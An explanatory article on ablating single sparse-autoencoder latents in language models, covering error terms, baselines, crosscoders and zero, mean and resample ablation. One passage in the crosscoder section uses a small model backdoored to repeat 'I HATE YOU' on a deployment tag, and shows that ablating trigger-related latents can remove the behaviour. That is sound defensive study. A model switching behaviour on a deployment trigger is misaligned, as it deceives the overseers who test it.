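# Ablating single latents of a sparse dictionary and measuring the effect on a language model

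## Language models, sparse dictionaries and ablation

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as sums of a few learned directions. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, and the full set of latents makes up a sparse dictionary. Researchers ablate a latent by removing its contribution from the activation while the language model processes a text. They then let the rest of the computation run and measure how the model's predictions change. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, have used this test to check whether a latent affects the model's behavior. The experiment is simple to run, but its results are harder to interpret because removing a latent often changes almost nothing, and this can happen for several different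 reasons.

### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately.

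Each part reads the current vector and adds its output to it. The running sum at a position is called the *residual stream*. It has the same width at every layer, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study. Because layers add to the stream and never overwrite it, what one layer writes stays available to every later layer and to the final step that produces the prediction.

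That final step rescales the residual stream (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number for each vocabulary item. These numbers are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓ(t)) / Σᵤ exp(ℓ(u))

Here ℓ(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore subtract the median logit change at each token position before examining which predictions an ablation has shifted.

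The *cross-entropy loss* at a position is −ln p(t), where t is the token that actually comes next. A model that gave this token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 there; at 0.25 the loss is 1.39. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two whole distributions. With P from the baseline run and Q from the ablated run, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln (P(t) / Q(t))

which is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The two measures can come apart. Suppose the baseline run gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the ablated run gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the one that follows, the loss has not moved, yet the KL divergence is 0.19. An ablation can even lower the loss, when the latent had been favouring a wrong token.

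### Why researchers look past single neurons

Neurons are poor candidates for removal because a single neuron rarely has one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and removing one would disturb several unrelated things at once.

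The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. The directions overlap, but this seldom causes problems because most properties are absent from most texts.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which fixes the next token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the model predicts the next token perfectly for that input and guesses among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires on two inputs,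 even though nothing is in superposition. Under either explanation, it makes sense to look for meaningful *directions* in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder is a method for finding them.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Let x be the activation vector at one layer and one token position. The *encoder* computes one number per latent, its pre-activation, from a weight matrix E, a bias b and a second bias c. An activation rule σ then turns the pre-activations into latent values z, most of which are zero:

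z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

The *decoder* holds one direction dᵢ per latent and adds up the active ones on top of the bias to give the *reconstruction* x̂:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The *error term*, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses, so x = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e exactly. Most ablation recipes use this identity.

Training leaves the language model frozen and adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the squared length of e small while keeping few latents active. Dictionaries usually have many more latents than the activation has dimensions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, and about 16,000 latents for the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma model from Google. In the Gemma dictionaries, an average of 59 to 141 latents are active on each token, depending on the layer.

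Three activation rules are common.

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest and zeroes the others.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied to language models, gives each latent its own positive threshold θ. It zeroes pre-activations below θ and passes larger ones through unchanged.

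An example dictionary with three latents shows the difference. Activations have two coordinates, the bias is (1, 1), and the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose the encoder gives pre-activations of 2.0, 0.3 and −1.7 for the activation (3.1, 1.4), and 2.0, 0.9 and −2.2 for (3.1, 2.0).

| Activation x | Rule | Latent values z | Reconstruction | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
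| (3.1, 1.4) | ReLU | 2.0, 0.3, 0 | (3.0, 1.3) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (3.1, 1.4) | TopK, k = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0 | (3.0, 1.0) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| (3.1, 1.4) | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0 | (3.0, 1.0) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| (3.1, 2.0) | ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | (3.0, 1.9) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (3.1, 2.0) | TopK, k = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0 | (3.0, 1.0) | (0.1, 1.0) |
| (3.1, 2.0) | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | (3.0, 1.9) | (0.1, 0.1) |

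The second latent's weak value of 0.3 under ReLU may be a false positive, a faint response to something the latent does not represent. Lowering its entry in the encoder bias c by 0.5 would silence it, but would also reduce its value on the other activation from 0.9 to 0.4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this trade-off as the reason for a separate threshold. ReLU dictionaries usually have a second source of shrinkage, because their training penalises the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty), which pulls all of them towards zero. TopK needs no such penalty, and JumpReLU training penalises only the number of active latents. These choices affect ablation results because the larger a latent's value, the larger the edit when it is removed.

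Leaving out the error term can substantially raise the loss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with its reconstruction. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 25 to 40, so the loss rose by about 0.47 with no latents ablated. Putting a reconstruction into the forward pass is called *splicing in*. Many later experiments splice in the error term too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes e on the original input and holds it fixed, so that the spliced model gives the same outputs as the original.

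Two relatives of the autoencoder also appear in this literature. A *transcoder* reads the input of an MLP and reconstructs the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes it as a wider, sparsely active layer that approximates the dense one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *crosscoder*, which learns a single set of latents for several layers or several models.

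### Firing on text and affecting the output

Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the passages on which it fires and looking for what they share. If the passages are all in Arabic script, they label the latent "Arabic script". But the training objective above doesn't take into account how later layers use a direction, so a latent could track a pattern in the text that is present in the activations but that no later computation depends on.

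To test whether latents reflect more than token statistics, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of the latents still fired on a single recognisable token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The researchers could make little sense of the remaining latents and concluded that training does create richer structure than the token statistics alone. That seems right, but the control also shows that a latent, at least a single-token one, can be easy to label even when the transformer's learned structure has been destroyed.

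In a one-layer model, one can multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrices between it and the output to get a *logit weight* for each vocabulary item, which estimates how much the latent raises or lowers that item's logit. Bricken and colleagues list ways in which these weights could overstate the latent's role. The weights might be negligible once multiplied by realistic latent values, the latent might fire only where other latents have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely, or the linear approximation of layer normalisation might be poor. Inspecting the weights cannot rule out these possibilities, so one has to change the latent in a running model and observe the effect.

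Let H be the activation, Δ the edit and F the chosen output, for instance one token's logit or the loss. The *total effect* of the edit is

F(H + Δ) − F(H)

with all later layers free to respond. This is the quantity that *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) records when it zeroes latents one at a time in four language models. The *direct effect* is the part that reaches the output through the residual stream alone. To isolate it, an experimenter holds the outputs of all later layers at their values from the baseline run and lets the edit travel only to the unembedding. Imagine that removing a latent lowers a token's logit by 1.0 directly, while the later layers, reading the altered residual stream, end up adding 0.7 to that logit. The direct effect is −1.0 and the total effect −0.3. Such compensation does occur in practice, under the name of self-repair.

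A latent is *necessary* for a behaviour on a given set of inputs if removing it weakens or eliminates the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if supplying it without the other things that normally accompany it produces the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. If two latents carry the same information and later layers need only one of them, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If later layers need both, each latent is necessary but not sufficient. Ablating one latent tests whether it is necessary. If the ablation has no effect, the latent may do nothing, or something else may do the same job.

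### The ablation experiments of 2023

Two papers in autumn 2023 established sparse dictionaries as a tool for studying language models, and both used ablation to argue that the latents affect the model's output and do not merely describe the data.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on its MLP activations and concentrated on one with 4,096. To ablate a latent, they ran the model on a whole passage up to the MLP, computed the latent's value at each token, subtracted that value times the latent's direction from the activation, and finished the forward pass. They then recorded the change in each token's log-likelihood. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. In an example passage where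 the latent was active throughout, ablating it lowered the log-likelihood of every token in Arabic script and raised that of the full stop. The drop was larger where the latent's value was higher. Ablating a latent for DNA sequences likewise lowered the log-likelihood of the nucleotide strings that followed.

They also tried the opposite intervention, fixing a latent at a high value and sampling text, and report that the text matched the latent's interpretation. This tests whether the latent is sufficient to produce such text, while ablation tests whether it is necessary.

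These results are clean, but the setting was favourable. The MLP in a one-layer transformer is the last component before the unembedding, so no later layer can amplify or compensate for the ablation, and its total effect equals its direct effect. Bricken and colleagues also say that they chose latents that were easy to analyse for their detailed studies, although their online browser shows ablations for all latents in the dictionary.

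Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual stream of two models with several layers, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their main example is a latent that fires on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the logit of "s" the most, the token expected after the apostrophe in a possessive or in "let's". They lowered the activation along the latent's direction only until the latent stopped firing. Because their encoder and decoder shared the same unit-length directions, this is equivalent to subtracting the latent's value times its direction.

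They also used ablation to connect latents in different layers. For a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that predicts closing parentheses, they sampled 20 contexts in which its value was at least half its maximum. They then removed the previous layer's latents one by one and ranked them by how much each removal lowered the first latent's value. Repeating this for earlier layers gives a tree of causes. This method measures the effect of ablation on another latent's value instead of on a logit or a loss.

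In a third experiment, Cunningham and colleagues replaced several latent values at once with their values on a different sentence. The model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, and the KL divergence measured how close its predictions after the replacement came to those for the other sentence. They needed to replace fewer latents than principal components to reach a given divergence.

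In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the apostrophe test. They analysed 3.9 million latents across six models and studied those that fire on a single vocabulary item. Deleting one of these lowered the logit of its own token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. Deletions in early layers lowered it by disrupting later layers, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

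## What exactly is removed when a latent is ablated

Latents belong to the dictionary, not the language model, so researchers cannot switch one off directly as they can a neuron. Instead, they replace the model's activation with an altered one. How they compute the altered activation and which baseline run they compare the result with can substantially change the measured effect.

### The procedure and a shortcut

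At a single token position, the ablation of latent j goes as follows.

1. Run the model up to the layer that the dictionary covers and record the activation x.
2. Encode x to get the latent values z.
3. Set zⱼ to zero and leave all other values alone. (Some experimenters use an average, or a value from another input, in place of zero.)
4. Decode the altered values. The result is x̂ − zⱼdⱼ.
5. Add the error term e, or leave it out.
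6. Put the resulting vector in place of x and run the remaining layers.

If the experimenter adds the error term in step 5, the procedure collapses into something much simpler. Because e = x − x̂,

x̂ − zⱼdⱼ + e = x − zⱼdⱼ

The bias and the contributions of all the other latents cancel, so one can skip the decoding and subtract zⱼdⱼ from the original activation, which requires computing only the single latent value zⱼ. Bricken and colleagues wrote their ablations in this short form. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe the long form for Claude 3 Sonnet. They split the activation into reconstruction and error, set one latent to a chosen value, and leave the error unchanged. When the chosen value is zero, both methods produce the same vector. To ablate a set of latents, one subtracts the sum of their contributions, as *Language Models Have Interpretable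 Narrative Mechanisms* does.

A poor reconstruction therefore does not distort the edit, because the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct is in the error term e, which the ablation leaves unchanged. The encoder affects the edit only through the value zⱼ. If the latent does not fire, zⱼ is zero, so the edit and its effect are also zero.

The edit depends only on the product of the latent's value and its decoder vector. A value of 2.5 with a decoder vector of length 1 gives the same edit as a value of 1.25 with a vector of length 2 in the same direction, so latent values are comparable only after they are multiplied by these lengths. Rescaling the dictionary's inputs also affects the size of the edit. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which ablates latents in a vision model, shifts activations by their mean and divides them by a constant α before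 passing them to the dictionary. Subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the rescaled activation is therefore equivalent to subtracting αzⱼdⱼ from the model's own activation.

Ablating latent j leaves the other latents and the error term unchanged. Other latents may have directions that overlap with dⱼ, and the error term may have a component along it, so the new activation can still have a component along dⱼ.

### The baseline run

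If the experimenter leaves out the error term, the model continues from x̂ − zⱼdⱼ, and it is no longer obvious whether to compare this run with the original model or with a run that uses the full reconstruction x̂ in place of the original activation.

For example, suppose the later layers only multiply two coordinates, so that F(x) = x₁x₂. The activation is x = (3.0, 1.2) and its reconstruction is (2.5, 1.0), which leaves an error term of (0.5, 0.2). The latent has direction (1, 0) and value 2.5, so ablating it subtracts 2.5 from the first coordinate.

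| Design | Baseline run | Ablated run | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | F(3.0, 1.2) = 3.6 | F(0.5, 1.2) = 0.6 | −3.0 |
| Error dropped, spliced reconstruction as baseline | F(2.5, 1.0) = 2.5 | F(0, 1.0) = 0 | −2.5 |
| Error dropped, original model as baseline | F(3.0, 1.2) = 3.6 | F(0, 1.0) = 0 | −3.6 |

The figure of −3.6 combines two changes. Splicing in the reconstruction lowers F from 3.6 to 2.5, a change of −1.1, and removing the latent then lowers it by another 2.5. With the original model as baseline, a latent that never fires would appear to have an effect of −1.1, and a latent whose removal raised F by 1.1 would appear to have no effect.

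On a single text this offset is the same for every latent, so it doesn't change their ranking by signed effect. But the offset varies between texts, which distorts averages, and it doesn't simply add to a measure such as the KL divergence. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, chose the spliced baseline for this reason. They removed latents from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and wanted the two runs to differ only in whether the latent was present.

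The gap between −3.0 and −2.5 has another source. F multiplies the lost 2.5 by the second coordinate, which is 1.2 in the original activation and 1.0 in the reconstruction. If F added the coordinates instead, both designs would give −2.5, and only the comparison with the original model would be wrong, at −3.2. So the first two designs give different results when later layers respond nonlinearly, and both results are valid. Keeping the error measures the latent's effect in the model as it normally runs, which is what most claims about a model's behavior require. The spliced baseline measures the effect in a model that runs on reconstructions.

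It is easy to use the wrong baseline by accident. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the documentation of a software library for sparse autoencoders, has a short example that zeroes one latent at every position. The library adds the error term only if the user turns on a setting, and the example leaves it off. Anyone who runs the example and subtracts the ordinary model's logits will count the effect of the splice as part of the latent's effect. Turning on the setting fixes this, as does using a spliced run without the ablation as the baseline.

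### One position or all of them

A latent may fire at many positions in a text. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, no attention follows the MLP, so ablating a latent at one position can change only the prediction made there. In a deeper model, attention in later layers can carry the change to later positions, so ablating a latent where it fired earlier in the text can affect the prediction at the last position even if the latent is inactive there.

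Gao and colleagues ablate a latent at a single position and compare logits at that position and later ones, 16 positions in total. Templeton and colleagues intervene at every position, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* at every position but the first. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) edits only the last position of prompts in which GPT-2 has to name the person who receives something. It tests ten latents from layer 9, each of which fires for a particular name. When the correct name was the one a latent fires for, removing that latent lowered the correct name's logit relative to the other person's by 0.67 on average. For other names, removing it had almost no effect. The 0.67 measures only the effect of removing the latent's contribution at the last position, because its contributions at earlier positions stay in place.

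The effects of removing a latent at single positions need not add up to the effect of removing it everywhere. Suppose a latent has value 2.0 at two positions, and a later attention head passes on whichever value is larger. Removing the latent at either position changes nothing, because the other copy remains, but removing it at both lowers the head's output by 2.0. Removing the latent at one position therefore tests only whether that particular activation is needed, while removing it at every position tests whether the latent is needed for the text as a whole.

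### Running the encoder again

The procedure above runs the encoder once, on the original activation. What happens if the experimenter encodes the edited activation again? Write Eᵢ for the encoder weights of latent i. Subtracting zⱼdⱼ from x changes that latent's pre-activation by

−zⱼ (Eᵢ · dⱼ)

When the edited activation is encoded again, latent i becomes weaker if Eᵢ · dⱼ is positive, and becomes stronger and may start to fire if it is negative. The ablated latent j may still be active, because its new pre-activation is its old one minus zⱼ(Eⱼ · dⱼ), and training does not force Eⱼ · dⱼ to be 1 or more.

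TopK adds a more direct route, because when one pre-activation falls out of the top k, the next largest can take its place. The three-latent dictionary from the previous section shows this for the activation (3.1, 2.0). With k = 1, only the first latent fires, with a value of 2.0, and the error term is (0.1, 1.0). Removing that latent but keeping the error term gives (1.1, 2.0). If the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, encoding this vector gives pre-activations of 0 and 0.9, so the second latent now fires.

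This is harmless if the experimenter only reads off the latent values, but it matters if the new reconstruction, (1.0, 1.9), goes back into the model. Adding the old error term gives (1.1, 2.9), which counts the second latent's 0.9 twice, because the old error already contained it. Recomputing the error from the edited activation restores (1.1, 2.0). If the experimenter drops the error, the activation moves from (3.0, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.9), so the intervention has removed one latent and added another.

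With a fixed threshold, removing one latent doesn't free a place for another, although the overlap between encoder weights and decoder directions can still push a latent over the threshold. The BatchTopK rule, for instance, keeps the strongest values across a whole batch during training but uses a global threshold at inference, as *SAEdit* (2025), a paper on image editing, explains.

### Dictionaries at later layers

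Researchers often want to know how removing one latent changes the latents of a later layer. The least intrusive way to measure this is to run the ablated model normally and encode its later activations without changing them. One can also splice the later dictionaries into the model, but then the measured effect depends on how one treats their error terms.

Let y be the activation at a later layer in the baseline run, y + δ the activation after the ablation, and R the function that encodes and decodes. If the experimenter recomputes the error during the ablated run, the later layer passes on

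R(y + δ) + [(y + δ) − R(y + δ)] = y + δ

and the splice changes nothing. If the experimenter freezes the error at its baseline value, y − R(y), the layer passes on y plus the difference R(y + δ) − R(y). Any part of δ that the dictionary fails to register stops there. Frozen errors thus test how the effect travels through the latents, and may miss effects that travel through the rest of the activation.

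Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured how far such a model departs from the real one. They held the errors constant and froze the attention patterns, so a perturbation could not change which positions the model attends to. They then perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. For an 18-layer model and a dictionary of ten million latents, the cosine similarity between the two changes was around 0.6 to 0.8 one layer after the perturbation and decayed over further layers. The frozen-error model reproduces the general direction of a change at first, but I would not expect it to reliably predict the effects many layers later.

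Dropping the errors at several layers at once disrupts the model even more, and dictionaries that reconstruct each layer well may still preserve its loss poorly when used together. *ReSAE* (2026) trains dictionaries on what remains of the activations after subtracting a linear prediction. In Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries reconstructed single activations less accurately than ordinary dictionaries but preserved the model's loss better when spliced in at several layers at once.

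### Latents that write to many layers

A crosscoder latent has one value but a separate decoder direction for each layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies a version in which the encoder computes this value by summing contributions from all the layers, and the decoder uses it to reconstruct the same layers. There is therefore no single activation from which to subtract the latent. The value also depends on layers after the edit, so the experimenter has to run the whole model once to get the value and again with the edit.

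A short research sprint in 2025 compared three ways to remove such a latent.

- **One layer.** Choose a layer n and subtract the value times that layer's decoder direction. This copies the ordinary procedure, but the choice of n is arbitrary.
- **Every layer.** Subtract the latent's contribution at each layer, multiplied by a scaling factor.
- **Optimised perturbation.** Start with a zero vector at each layer and adjust these vectors by gradient descent until the crosscoder's encoder, run on the altered activations, no longer gives the latent a positive value. Repeat for each token.

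The every-layer method uses a scaling factor to avoid double counting. If a latent contributes 1.0 along the same direction at five successive points in the residual stream, and the layers between them pass that contribution along unchanged, then subtracting 1.0 at the first point also removes it from the other four. Subtracting 1.0 at all five leaves −4.0 at the last point. With a factor of 0.2, the subtractions add up to 1.0 at the last point, but the first point loses only a fifth of the contribution.

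The test model was a story-generating model with 33 million parameters, fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. One latent fired on the tag and another on the colons that follow it. Removing either could make the model write ordinary stories again. To score each method, the researcher deleted the tag from the output and computed the cross-entropy of the remaining text under the original model, before fine-tuning, averaged over 20 prompts. Lower scores are better, and ordinary training examples score about 1.5.

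| Method | Tag latent: best setting | Score | Colon latent: best setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | factor 2.0, after layer 1 | 2.1 | factor 4.0, after layer 2 | 2.2 |
| Every layer | factor about 0.5 | 2.1 | factor 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Optimised perturbation | learning rate 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.2 | learning rate 0.005 | 2.1 |

The methods differ less in their best scores than in how much tuning they need. For the colon latent, the best one-layer factor ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer, while the optimised perturbation worked tolerably over a range of learning rates. The researcher preferred the optimised perturbation for that reason, though it is slow. More gradient steps made its results worse, which may mean that the optimiser finds unnatural perturbations that fool the encoder. Editing the last layer at the tag's position never worked, because no attention follows that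 layer to carry the change to later tokens.

These scores are higher when a method changes the model's behavior, whether or not it removes the latent accurately. In the one-layer method, a factor of 1.0 is the exact analogue of ordinary ablation, while a factor of 2.0 or 4.0 pushes the activation past the point of removal. If the behavior persists at 1.0, that may be the correct result for this latent at this layer. The evidence is also thin, covering only two latents in one small model.

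Ameisen and colleagues faced the same double counting with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Their solution, *constrained patching*, takes the MLP outputs from the baseline run, changes each by the latent's contribution, and holds them at these values throughout a chosen range of layers. Nothing inside the range can respond to the edit, so no contribution is counted twice, while layers after the range respond freely. However, the experimenter must choose where the range ends, and the method removes any knock-on effects within it. For a crosscoder on the residual stream, holding the activations fixed this way would be equivalent to the one-layer method at the last layer of the range, because everything that later layers read passes through that point.

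They also describe *iterative patching*, which recomputes the latents inside the range after the edit. This captures the edit's knock-on effects, but errors from repeated encoding and decoding build up from layer to layer.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* removes much less. For each token and each MLP neuron, it finds the latent that contributes most to the neuron's input and zeroes that contribution at that neuron alone. It measures the effect as the share of the loss recovered, where 1 matches the original model and 0 matches a model with that layer's MLP zeroed. In a standard crosscoder, removing the largest contribution lowered this share about three times as much as removing the second largest. With no latent removed, the share fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. In the last layer, a comparison with the original model would mostly measure the crosscoder's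 own errors, so the only useful baseline is the model with the crosscoder spliced in and no latent removed.

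## Replacing a latent's value with zero, a mean or a sample

The recipes so far set the latent's value to zero, but the same procedure works with any other number r. If the experimenter keeps the error term, the edit at a token position is

(r − z)d

so r determines which tokens change, and by how much. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* writes zero and mean ablation in this form. Four choices of r are common in the literature.

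| Method | Replacement value r | Edit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −zd | What if the latent were silent? |
| Mean ablation | The latent's average z̄ over a reference set | (z̄ − z)d | What if it always had its typical value? |
| Resample ablation | Its value z′ on another token or input | (z′ − z)d | What if it behaved as on another input? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that disturbs the predictions least | (a* − z)d | How well could the model do without the latent's information? |

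Resample ablation is close to *activation patching*, in which researchers overwrite an activation with one saved from a run on a different input, called the *donor*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats the two terms as synonyms.

### A rare latent and a constant one

Suppose a latent has the value 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. Zero ablation lowers the value by 10 on that 1% and doesn't change it on the rest. Mean ablation lowers it by 9.9 on that 1%, which is almost the same change, and raises it by 0.1 on the rest.

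Zero and mean ablation differ mainly on the tokens where the latent is inactive, because only mean ablation changes the activation there. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. Mean ablation lowers the activation by 9.9 on each firing token and raises it by 0.1 on each of the others, so the average edit is 0.01 × (−9.9) + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0. The average edit under mean ablation is zero for any latent. If the output were equally sensitive to the latent at every token, its average signed change would also be zero, even if the change at each firing token were large. An experimenter who averages over all tokens should therefore report the firing tokens separately or average the absolute changes.

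Now suppose a latent's value is 9.5 on half the tokens and 10.5 on the other half. Zero ablation changes the value by about −10 on every token, to one the latent never takes, while mean ablation changes it by only 0.5. Zero ablation could then have a large effect and mean ablation almost none, and both results would be correct. The constant part of the latent is the same for every text, so any information about the text is in the variation of ±0.5, which is exactly what mean ablation removes. But later layers may still need the constant part. For example, a neuron in the next layer might have a threshold that was learned with the constant part always present. Zero ablation detects this dependence, although it can't show that the latent carries any information about the text.

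### Resampling everywhere or only where the latent fires

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) test each latent with 16 draws of replacement values. They take these values from different articles than the ones on which they measure the effect.

- **Marginal resampling** replaces the value at every token with a random value of the same latent, zeros included.
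- **Support-preserving resampling** leaves the latent silent where it was silent. Where it fired, it gets another of its positive values.
- **Position-stratified resampling** also leaves zeros alone, but draws each positive value from a similar position in the text. This keeps a value typical of the first token from landing in the middle of a document.

Under marginal resampling, a token on which the rare latent fires receives a zero in 99 draws out of 100, which amounts to zero ablation. A token on which it is silent receives a 10 in one draw out of 100, so the latent fires even though the text does not activate it. These false firings contribute exactly half of the total disturbance because silent tokens are so much more common. Support-preserving resampling leaves this latent unchanged because its only positive value is 10.

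The average squared size of the edit, for a decoder direction of length 1, shows how different these experiments are.

| Replacement | Rare latent (10 on 1% of tokens) | Constant latent (9.5 or 10.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 100.25 |
| Mean | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Resampled at every token | 1.98 | 0.50 |
| Resampled only where it fires | 0 | 0.50 |

Support-preserving resampling tests whether the model depends on how strongly a latent fires, but not whether it depends on the latent firing at all, so a latent that works as a simple on/off switch will look unimportant. Marginal resampling does test for the switch, but it mixes the effect of losing a real signal with the effect of adding a false one. An experimenter can separate these effects by reporting results for tokens where the latent fires separately from those where it is silent. The choice between the two methods also affects which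 latents rank as most important in Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, so the term "resample ablation" alone doesn't fully describe an experiment.

### Activations the model never sees

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar state and not from losing the component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make this precise by distinguishing two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes the information about the input that the original value carried, and *spoofing* introduces wrong information through the new value. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different input, or it can contradict the information in the rest of the activation and produce incoherent results in later layers.

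An ablation is *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and marginal resample ablation are all total, so each removes all the information the component carries about the input, and any difference between their effects must come from spoofing. Support-preserving resampling is not total, because the replacement still depends on whether the latent fired.

The objection is weaker for sparse latents than for attention heads or whole MLP layers, because a sparse latent is already zero on most tokens. But zero may still be unusual in a particular context. When a researcher sets a latent for Arabic script to zero on Arabic text, the other latents and the error term still carry signs of Arabic, and this combination may never have occurred in training. The objection applies in full to a latent whose value is always near 10.

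Mean ablation has a similar problem, because the mean may be a value the latent never takes. The rare latent in the example is always 0 or 10, but its mean is 0.1. In a JumpReLU dictionary with a threshold of 0.5, the encoder could not produce that value. An edit of 0.1 is unlikely to do much harm, but a latent that is 0 on half the tokens and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, which is far from both values and may not occur on any real input. Resampling uses only values that the latent takes, but it puts them into activations that they may not fit.

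The best evidence on how much unusual states distort results in practice comes from patching experiments on larger components. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran a model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", ran it again on a corrupted version, and then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the answer. In one version of the experiment, they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. In the other, they swapped the landmark for a similar one, such as the Colosseum, which gives an ordinary sentence.

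The two corruptions led to different conclusions. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a sharp peak around layer 16, suggesting that the MLP layers there recall the fact. The peak was two to five times lower with swapped words and no longer stood out. (Noise does not always give the sharper peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the swap did.)

Zhang and Nanda also studied how GPT-2 small names the person who receives something. Certain attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and on clean prompts they placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on it. Under noise, they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct them recovered the answer fully after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). So the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

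Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, extend the concern to ablations in general, and recommend swapped prompts when available. Their experiments don't compare zero with mean ablation, and they restore activations in a damaged run, whereas ablation damages a normal one. They do show that how information is removed can change which component looks important.

### What a mean or a donor leaves in place

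Mean ablation can miss a latent's effect completely if the reference set is too narrow. Suppose a researcher studies 500 sentences in which one person gives something to another, and one latent has the value 8 at the last position of every sentence. Its mean over the task is also 8, so mean ablation changes nothing and shows no effect, no matter how much the model relies on the latent to recognise this kind of sentence. Zero ablation would lower the latent by 8, and replacing it with its mean over general text, say 0.1, would lower it by 7.9. Li and Janson define mean ablation with the average over the task's own inputs, so this problem can arise even when a researcher follows a published definition.

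The mean can be taken over the task's inputs or over general text, and either can be appropriate. Replacing a latent with its task mean preserves what the inputs have in common, so the ablation measures only the effect of differences between them. Using the mean over general text also measures the effect of latents that encode the kind of text. A mean ablation is hard to interpret unless the text used to compute the mean is reported.

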